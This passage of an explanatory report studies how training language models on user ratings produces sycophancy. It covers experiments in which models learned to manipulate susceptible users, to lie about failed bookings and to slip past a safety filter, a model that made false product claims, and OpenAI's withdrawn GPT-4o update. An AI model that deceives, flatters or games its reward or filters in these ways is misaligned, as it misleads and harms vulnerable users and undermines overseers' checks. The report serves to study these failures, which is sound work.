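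The model easily learned to recognise susceptible users. The original profiles described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In another run, the groups differed only in that one liked red and the other blue, and the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. Williams and colleagues also tried giving both groups identical opening messages, so that the model could tell them apart only from the later conversation. With half of the users susceptible, the model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with that group and 20% of conversations with the others.

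### What an average leaves out

Suppose the true quality of answers runs from 1 to 10. After training, 98% of users get answers that are 0.2 points better, and 2% get answers that are 5 points worse. The average change is

0.98 × 0.2 − 0.02 × 5 = +0.096

and the new model looks like an improvement. In fact no treatment of the 2%, however bad, could make the average fall. Cancelling the gain of the majority would take a drop of 9.8 points, and the scale has room for only 9. User ratings would look better still, since the people who get the worst answers are pleased with them.

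A developer could deal with the rarity of susceptible users by reading enough real conversations. A random sample of 150 would contain at least one from this group about 95% of the time. Standard safety tests miss the behaviour because their prompts do not contain the cues that trigger it, and adding more prompts of the same kind does not fix this. A test with 10,000 questions may include no susceptible users at all.

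Williams and colleagues ran their models through two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Training often left the scores unchanged even when every user had been susceptible, and when only 2% were, the scores no longer differed from the starting model's. They compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, though nobody planted this one. They suggest inspecting replies to the kinds of conversation used in training. Only the developer can do that, and outside testers would have to guess which cues trigger the behaviour.

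Newer tests measure the behaviour more directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) had people in the United States, Britain and India talk to a model about public policy, finance and health. It measured how often the model used manipulative techniques and, separately, whether participants changed their beliefs or made different choices when something real was at stake. This is far more informative than a quiz about flattery, but averages could still hide a small group of participants who fared badly.

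Personalisation gives a model more information about each user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that models should learn what each individual wants, but concedes that such a model could exploit a user's emotional vulnerabilities.

### Safety data and filters

Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the examples. But it improved the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those would have concluded that it worked. A likely reason it had so little effect on the harmful behaviour is that the safety data contained no profiles of susceptible users, so it reinforced good behaviour in conversations where the model already behaved well.

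Filtering was somewhat more effective. GPT-4o-mini screened the conversations before each round of training and removed those it classified as harmful. Williams and colleagues tried four versions of this filter, including one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples, and none was clearly the best.

In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had gone through, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter's input included the failed bookings, and its instructions gave concealing an error as an example of deception, but it often let these conversations through.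 The filter is also a proxy, and training can favour behaviour that gets past it.

### Rushed raters, simulated users, small models

Short time limits can explain why Wen's judges made so many mistakes before the model was trained, but they cannot by themselves explain why the judges made more afterwards, since the limits stayed the same. Hurried judgement is also common in practice, and Wen and colleagues note that volunteer raters often spend about a minute on each rating. But they did not vary the time, so the experiment does not show how much the effect would shrink if judges had an hour.

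The objection to simulated users is stronger. The susceptible users rewarded harmful replies because the researchers had told the simulator to rate that way. Some of the settings are also clearly artificial, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge: the booking tool always fails, and users who take the risky action always have a good experience. The study therefore shows what training on such ratings does, but does not estimate how many real people would give them. The 2% result makes the assumption that real users would do so easier to accept, because only a few need to. Chandna and colleagues, who doubt the evidence about paid raters, accept that optimising for user feedback has led to misleading behaviour in a real product.

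Paid raters are also harder than users to exploit in this way. A model in training usually has no information about the rater who will score its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. When users give the feedback, the model can use their messages and stored profiles to tailor its answers to each of them.

Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, with less tuning of the training settings. All of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and it isn't obvious whether more capable models would show more or less of this behaviour. A more capable model finds the right answer more often, so it can more easily win approval by being accurate. It is probably also better at arguing convincingly for a wrong answer and at identifying who will accept one.

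### Judges who know how things turned out

Better-informed judges seem to remove much of the effect when the facts can be checked. Wen and colleagues trained their models a second time on the true score, which is equivalent to using a judge who is never wrong. Accuracy rose, and people's acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than it had under the flawed rewards. The reading replication supports this, since accuracy rose most when the reward model was given the passage.

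*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea in a simulated shop where the assistant could see each product's features but the shopper had to ask about them. A shopper who rates the conversation as soon as it ends has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and what the assistant said shapes that prediction. Liang and colleagues therefore simulated the purchase and showed the rater its outcome before asking for a rating. This can help even if the simulation is inaccurate, because the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes as long as the simulation does not depend on what the assistant said.

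Each purchase received a score from the shopper's point of view. Buying nothing scored 0, a product without the required feature scored −1, and a suitable one scored up to 1, depending on its price. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while the average score fell below zero, so the simulated shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. When raters saw the outcome before rating, both satisfaction and the average score rose. The raters in training were language models, but a study with human participants also found that the assistant trained on these later ratings led to better purchases and more satisfied shoppers.

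*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, examines the assistant trained on immediate ratings in more detail. Before training, the assistant told shoppers that a product had the feature they wanted in 12% of cases where its information showed the feature was missing, and in 21% of cases where it had no information. After training, those figures were 68% and 85%. Where the product did have the feature, the figure rose from 88% to 98%. The three cases were equally common in the test, so the assistant had grounds for 73% of its positive claims before training and 39% afterwards. A shopper who ignored the assistant and assumed the feature was there would have been right in at least a third of cases. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that it was no more confused about the products after training, but was less likely to report the facts. These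 are the models from the shop experiment, so the finding adds detail to that result but does not independently confirm it.

This remedy suits a shop unusually well because the outcome arrives quickly and everyone agrees on what counts as a bad one. The consequences of bad advice about a drinking habit may take years to appear, and simulating them would be guesswork. Someone who wants a chatbot to endorse their political views may never regret the endorsement, in which case their rating in hindsight would be as high as their first.

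## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Most of the experiments on user feedback used language models to simulate the users, but in April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that it had trained partly on ratings from real users. OpenAI withdrew the model within days because it flattered people. The company explained what had happened in a short notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then on 2 May in a fuller account of the training and pre-release checks, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

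### Rollout and withdrawal

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day.

Users soon complained of absurd praise. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. It also reassured people who said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

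OpenAI spent two days watching usage and feedback. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, because this was the quickest way to reduce the damage. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

The late-March version that OpenAI restored had problems too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times. They report that OpenAI called the withdrawn version HH and the restored version GG. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. But OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have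 been worse at mathematics, science and coding.

### The suspected cause

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once. These measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The weights on these signals affect how the resulting model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory (information from a user's earlier conversations) and added newer data.

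Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

OpenAI tests many small training changes separately before combining them, which can be misleading. As a hypothetical example, suppose the reference policy flatters the user in 30% of its answers, the penalty strength β is 0.2, and the original reward scores every flattering answer 1 point below a candid one. Three changes then each raise the reward for flattering answers by 0.4. As with agreement, training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the reward for a flattering answer minus the reward for a candid one.

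| Changes included | Reward gap | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 0.3% |
| Any one | −0.6 | 2% |
| Any two | −0.2 | 14% |
| All three | +0.2 | 54% |

A developer who tested each change alone would find flattery in 2% of answers in each case and might reasonably approve all three. The effects of the real changes may not have combined so simply, but the example shows why developers also need to test the combined model for flattery.

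OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It published no ablation, in which the model is retrained with one change left out at a time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI reached a firmer conclusion internally, that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This conclusion fits the public account, but it also comes from OpenAI, and the reporters give no measurements.

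The thumbs data may not have been the whole cause. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows AI products, was surprised that OpenAI, which had collected these ratings for years, had apparently never used them this way before. Yet OpenAI's first notice describes thumbs feedback as a regular part of teaching its models, so the April signal may have been a new use of the ratings rather than the first use. If the signal was new in April, it cannot explain why the March version was sycophantic. Memory is a less likely cause, because OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

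### What each check showed

The update went through four kinds of checks before release. The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, which the Model Spec explicitly discouraged. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet turned that research into release tests. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

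A failed safety evaluation could block a release. These evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress over time. A model could pass all these tests and still encourage a well-meaning user to quit a job in anger.

The only warning came from the expert testers, who talk to each new model before release in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". According to OpenAI, some thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a much clearer warning. Members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user, and three employees said the team opened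 a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be literally true if that discussion took place outside the formal testing. But if the employees are right, OpenAI made the warning sound vaguer than it was.

The last check was an A/B test. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their behaviour with that of other users. It looked at thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. The users seemed to like the update. Four employees told the reporters that people preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

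This result could not reveal the drift, because the test measured the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded. It was like judging a policy in one of the gold-reward experiments by its own proxy reward. Either a more useful model or a more flattering one would probably have won the test, so the result did little to help OpenAI tell which it had.

The test may have made the drift worse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI made many candidate versions, narrowed them to a handful using intelligence and safety scores, and then tested those on users, where HH did best. Picking the winner of such a test is best-of-n selection on a small scale, applied to whole models instead of answers, with user approval as the reward. It selects for flattery if the candidates differ in how much they flatter and users like being flattered.

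It's less obvious why users liked the model in the test but others hated it so soon afterwards. The average response may have been favourable even though a large minority was annoyed, or users may have enjoyed the praise at first and tired of it with repetition. OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, which fits the second explanation. The complaints also came from people who recognised the flattery, since anyone who believed it would have had no reason to complain.

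The offline tests and user metrics looked good, but some of OpenAI's expert testers had misgivings. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. The results deserved less weight than they got. The user metrics measured the same proxy used in training, and the offline tests did not cover sycophancy, so the experts were the only direct check on it. The original choice still had some justification, since a company that stopped every update a tester found slightly off would release very little, and this one took only a day or so to reverse.

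### What OpenAI promised and what it has reported since

In its 2 May account, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve each model's behaviour before launch. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could now block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. OpenAI also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, test adherence to the Model Spec more thoroughly, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, but it promised to announce such updates in future, along with their known limitations. In its earlier notice, it had also promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight when using feedback.

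The best-documented change is that OpenAI now measures sycophancy. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it graded answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real ones and used the grades as a reward in training, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test prompts, the sycophancy score was 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for the fast version of GPT-5 and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests, which it had not done in April. Sycophantic answers were 69% less common with the fast version than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

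These figures compare GPT-5 with the GPT-4o of August 2025, so they do not show how sycophantic the withdrawn version was. The sycophancy grade is also a proxy, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the same grader produced both the training reward and the test results. If it did, the measured improvement partly shares the weakness of the April test.

OpenAI has continued to face pressure to please users since the update. Its *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) acknowledges that reducing sycophancy can sometimes reduce user satisfaction. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and the company soon made it warmer, with more phrases such as "good question". Its internal tests found no increase in flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that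 set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Silberling's *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (2026) reports that GPT-4o stayed available until February 2026, when it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy.

OpenAI has disclosed much less about its use of feedback, which it suspected of causing the problem. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company has "changed how we use feedback" and is improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but gives no details. OpenAI still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, and HH had done well on daily return.

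OpenAI's tests now cover more behaviour. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, introduced an evaluation of emotional reliance, and Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, presented tests of how well models follow the Model Spec. OpenAI has also developed deployment simulation, in which a candidate model continues a representative sample of real past conversations before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that coverage then depends largely on simulating enough conversations and having a method sensitive enough to find the misbehaviour in them. A large enough sample would include the rare, susceptible users whom standard tests miss. Detecting misbehaviour is harder for sycophancy, because an auditor has to know when agreement is unwarranted. In its retrospective studies, OpenAI tracked 20 categories of unwanted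 behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools.

In August 2026, OpenAI again released a model after offline tests had raised a concern and online tests had not. The system card for that month's ChatGPT models, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), includes tests of emotional reliance but has no section on sycophancy. In deliberately difficult conversations with simulated users about self-harm, 9.9% of the replies from one of the new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke OpenAI's policies, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI released it because online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and promised to investigate the disparity. The online evidence was better than in 2025 because it covered bad responses and not just whether users were pleased. But very rare failures are hard to detect in an online experiment, so the online result isn't enough to dismiss the offline one.

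### The goblins

OpenAI diagnosed a second incident much better, and its consequences were much milder. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per answer as ChatGPT's other answers.

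To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the two words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to the answers containing them. This test is similar to the comparison of average rewards that predicts changes in sycophancy under weak optimisation pressure. OpenAI published nothing comparable for flattery in GPT-4o. Flattery is harder to study because recognising it takes judgement, whereas a computer can count uses of the word "goblin".

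The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality that OpenAI had rewarded. During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data. It describes a loop in which models write such examples and later training on them reinforces the habit. A reward for one group of users can therefore change the answers that everyone gets, and a reward for pleasing people who like flattery could do the same.

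The models' habit of mentioning goblins persisted through several generations, while the flattering update lasted only a few days. The flattery was potentially more harmful, because encouraging someone to stop taking medication could injure them, whereas a stray goblin in a metaphor is at most irritating. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding assistant, Codex, to limit mentions of goblins.

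## How much drift harms people: experiments and usage data

OpenAI explained how its models came to flatter people and mention goblins, but it published little about how this affected users. Researchers have found, in randomised experiments and records of ordinary use, that agreeable models do affect people, though most of the effects are small or rare. Nobody has determined how much drift makes people worse off.

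### Worse off than with what

Any claim that drift harms people needs a stated comparison. If someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel with their sister, and it takes their side and drafts a message to her, they may be better off than with no chatbot, because they at least get in touch with her. They may also be worse off than with a chatbot that asked how the sister saw the quarrel.

To isolate the harm from preference fine-tuning, researchers would have to compare the fine-tuned model with the reference policy it started from. Wen's team made that comparison, but with paid judges who were not personally affected by the answers. Experiments on personal advice have mostly compared an agreeable model with a less agreeable one. They set the level of agreement through the model's instructions, so they show how agreement affects people but not how much of it training causes.

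### Agreement compared with disapproval

In the best-known work of this kind, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how often 11 leading models endorse what a user has done. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. The human figure for those posts is zero only because the researchers selected them by the community's verdict, and any fallible judge would side with some of the writers.

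They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined that they had written one of four condemned posts, and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight rounds. One version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng and colleagues, 2025).

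The table shows how far the agreeing replies shifted people's answers, relative to the disapproving ones, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

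Neither the tone nor the label changed these effects. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those the model had agreed with apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Yet people rated the agreeing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they also trusted the agreeing model more and were more inclined to use it again. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

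How much of this counts as harm depends on whether the participants were in the right. Outside readers had condemned the behaviour in the imagined conflicts, so by their judgment, participants who came away feeling justified were mistaken. But the researchers chose real conflicts that were ambiguous, and some of the participants in those presumably had no reason to apologise.

The comparison may also overstate the effect of agreement. The disapproving model's replies condemned people whatever they had done, so the gap of 1.04 points could come from agreement raising their confidence, from disapproval lowering it, or from both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often read "neutral" replies as tacit agreement. They also measured intentions straight after the conversation, so nobody knows how many participants with real conflicts went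 on to make amends.

### Agreement compared with neutrality

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral model in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. To produce its replies, they had GPT-4o answer normally and then used a second pass to remove any validation. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans either had 12 conversations about personal matters with an agreeable, neutral or challenging model, or had no conversations. The suggested topics involved questionable choices, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, where uncritical support could be harmful.

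People who used the agreeable model were less satisfied with their social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations). They did not spend less time with other people, but they became nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the model as to friends and family.

The study found no significant difference on its other three main outcomes: how well people felt understood by others, how open they were to being wrong, and how favourably they compared themselves with the average person. Mood did not differ either. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so it deserves less weight than a main outcome. The researchers measured it during the trial, when the group without a chatbot was not answering surveys, so the result does not show that an agreeable model is worse than no model.

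In another experiment, with 1,099 people, participants who had one conversation about a conflict with an agreeable model did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked with a neutral model. This suggests that disapproval produced part of the gap that Cheng's team found, but it is not conclusive, because a person can feel more justified without blaming anyone else more.

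Users liked agreement in this study too. When 500 people tried all three models without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another model to say theirs gave the most useful advice.

### Varying the dose

These experiments compared only two or three levels of agreement, too few to show where harm begins. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied a related trait more finely. They found a direction in the internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B that makes the model seek a relationship with the user, through warmth, humour and claims to have feelings. They added or subtracted this direction at strengths ranging from −1,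 which makes the model cold and formal, to +1, which makes it warmest.

For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked every weekday to a model set to one of five levels of warmth. Attachment and enjoyment were highest at moderately warm settings and lower at the warmest. Compared with the cold settings, the warm ones left people about 6 points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended. In the first session people found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of first conversations, if used for training, would therefore overstate how much people like warmth in the long run.

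Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health from a month of use, and their curves showed no dose at which health began to suffer. They also compared 100 models released since 2023 and placed the median 2025 model at 0.28 on their scale of relationship-seeking. A safety threshold would need this kind of measurement, but it doesn't show how much preference fine-tuning contributed to the trait, and relationship-seeking is not the same as sycophancy.

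Some products are much more sycophantic than others. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models whether everyday choices were good or bad and kept the topics on which each model gave a consistent verdict. They then asked again as a user who preferred the opposite verdict. Gemini 3 Flash reversed its verdict 5.3% of the time, compared with 55.7% for Mistral 7B. Among the 12 models with scores on a public leaderboard, the more capable ones reversed their verdicts less often.

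Some of those reversals may be sensible, since a person's preferences can affect whether a choice is good for them. Reversals were most common on education (39%) and much less common on health (13%). Still, an experiment with one heavily agreeable model is weak evidence about users of a model that rarely yields to them.

### A week of Claude conversations

Usage data show how often the kinds of conversation tested in experiments occur in practice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), whose first author also led the 2023 work on raters and sycophancy, is the largest study of such data. It used Anthropic's privacy-preserving analysis tool to have Claude classify 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025.

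The researchers looked for disempowerment, meaning that a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Transcripts seldom show what the user did next, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality, as when the model confirms a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. It arose most often through sycophantic validation and rarely through outright fabrication. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

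Some transcripts also contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users had apparently adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting people. In 0.018%, users had acted against their values, typically by sending a message the model wrote, which they then regretted.

A higher share of ratings were thumbs-up in conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than in conversations in general. The share was also above average where users had adopted a distorted belief. It was well below average where they had acted against their values, and they often expressed regret in those conversations. Users therefore seem to rate harmful conversations above average unless they notice the harm.

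The preference model did better than the raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and applied best-of-n with an Anthropic preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The share of disempowering answers stayed roughly level as n increased, even though a larger n optimises the reward more strongly. In terms of the covariance condition, the reward was almost uncorrelated with the behaviour. But Sonnet 4.5 had already been fine-tuned, and this test cannot show how that affected the starting rate.

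The study examined a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, which is the closest it comes to a comparison with earlier models. Disempowerment potential became more common over the period, rising sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the increase continued for months, and the people giving ratings may have changed or become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Sharma's team does not attribute the increase to any model.

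### From conversations to people

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million weekly users who each have ten conversations a week. At a rate of 0.048%, about 480,000 of those billion conversations would contain signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. That would be 480,000 people a week if each conversation came from a different person, or 48,000 if the affected people showed these signs in all ten of their conversations. The study did not link conversations to users, so it cannot narrow that range. Many of the same people would probably be counted again the following week.

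Classification errors matter a great deal at such low rates. If Claude wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 4,000, about half of the 480,000 would be false alarms. But many people who act on a false belief never come back to tell the chatbot, so Sharma's team considers its rates a probable lower bound.

The count also includes people who would have adopted a distorted belief with any chatbot. Nobody has published the model's rate before preference fine-tuning. If it was 0.040%, training would be responsible for 80,000 of the 480,000 conversations, but if it was 0.060%, training would have reduced the total.

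*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with other people. But people may also rely more on a companion because they are becoming lonelier, and nearly two-thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey.

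### When a persuasive chatbot barely persuades

Large effects in an experiment can shrink in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject arose naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

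The eight weeks of covert influence moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. On a broader index of three questions, the covert effect was just large enough to distinguish from zero and about a tenth the size of the open one.

Part of the reason was that the covert chatbot had few chances to make its argument. It raised basic income in only 3.4% of its conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the argument. But people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations, and their views changed no more than those of other users. A passing remark seems to persuade people much less than a conversation devoted to the subject.

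The experiments on sycophancy resemble the single open conversation, because the researchers made sure that participants discussed a personal conflict. The effects that Cheng's team found would be much smaller if averaged over everything people do with a chatbot. The comparison has limits. Velez and colleagues put the tilt into the chatbot's instructions, and training might produce a more persuasive tilt. Sycophancy can also occur more often, since any opinion a user expresses can prompt it. And users tend to dislike being argued with. Those who talked to the covert chatbot were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, whereas people prefer models that agree with them. Users' reactions therefore give companies a reason to avoid covert persuasion but not flattery.

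The evidence that agreement changes political beliefs is less clear. Ibrahim's team cites a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues in which sycophantic conversations made people's attitudes more extreme. But *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that a model instructed to reinforce people's views failed to do so, and that talking politics with a model generally left people less confident.

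### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

The most serious claims of harm from sycophancy are allegations in lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that GPT-4o's humanlike manner and tendency toward sycophancy led to his death. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* lists claims of wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

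Seven more suits followed in November, four of them over suicides. They allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, November 2025). A suit over a murder-suicide in Connecticut alleges that OpenAI instructed ChatGPT not to challenge false premises and cut months of safety testing to a week (Fortune, December 2025). The mother of Alice Carrier, who died at 24, also sued in June 2026. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that the chatbot was "knowingly calibrated to keep her engaged at the expense of her safety".

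Such cases could produce evidence that researchers lack. Transcripts show what the model wrote over months, and courts can order a company to hand over test results, internal warnings and records of how it weighted its rewards. If OpenAI still has earlier versions of the model, experts could give each version the same conversations and check whether the replies became more dangerous at a particular stage of training.

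A verdict alone would establish little about training, because a court can hold a company liable for weak safeguards or a missing warning without deciding why the model answered as it did. If OpenAI did instruct the model to accept false premises, at least part of the cause would be that instruction rather than drift. Adam Raine's conversations began in September 2024, seven months before the update that OpenAI withdrew for flattery, so that update cannot explain how they developed. Lawsuits also cannot show how often such conversations lead to harm, because they leave out people who had similar conversations and were not harmed.

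### What a dose-response study would need

No study appears to link KL distance, or the gap between proxy and gold reward, to how often people are harmed. Research on overoptimisation measures lost reward. A 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues, for example, treats sycophantic agreement, padding and invented reasoning as complementary strategies that widen the gap between proxy and true reward, which is a claim about scores rather than harm. The experiments with people do not report how far their models had moved from a reference policy.

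To connect drift with harm, a developer could save versions of a model throughout one training run, from the reference policy to well past the peak in gold reward, and record each version's KL distance, proxy reward and gold reward. KL distance does not show how harmful a change is, so the developer would also need to measure the behaviour suspected of causing harm. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers a validated way for people or models to rate sycophancy. Of the scale's three facets, excitement is associated with favourable impressions of the model but obsequiousness is not, so a study should record them separately.

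The developer would then randomly assign people to one of the versions or to no chatbot, and follow them for months. It would have to measure both how they felt and what they did, such as whether they made up with a friend or stopped a treatment.

The size of such a study depends on how rare the harm is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates of injury, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

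n = 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people. If one version injures one user in 10,000 and another injures two, that comes to about 235,000 people per group. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations in social satisfaction takes only about 390. Academic trials can therefore detect mild effects on ordinary users, but only a company with a very large product could measure rare injuries.

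Companies' A/B tests already provide much of what such a study needs, though they would also have to record what happens to users. A company could not ethically give people a model it believed to be dangerous, so the study could include only models it considered fit to release and would need rules for stopping early. The threshold for harm might therefore lie outside the range the study could test.

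The threshold may also differ from person to person. The mild effects in Ibrahim's trial were not concentrated among people with weaker social ties or more trust in AI, but in the Claude data, signs of actual harm became more common as users showed more vulnerability or attachment. If only 2% of people are susceptible to serious harm, a group of 390 would include about eight of them. A study would have to recruit such people deliberately to learn what dose they can tolerate.

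## When a fixed objective leads to catastrophe: a 2026 model

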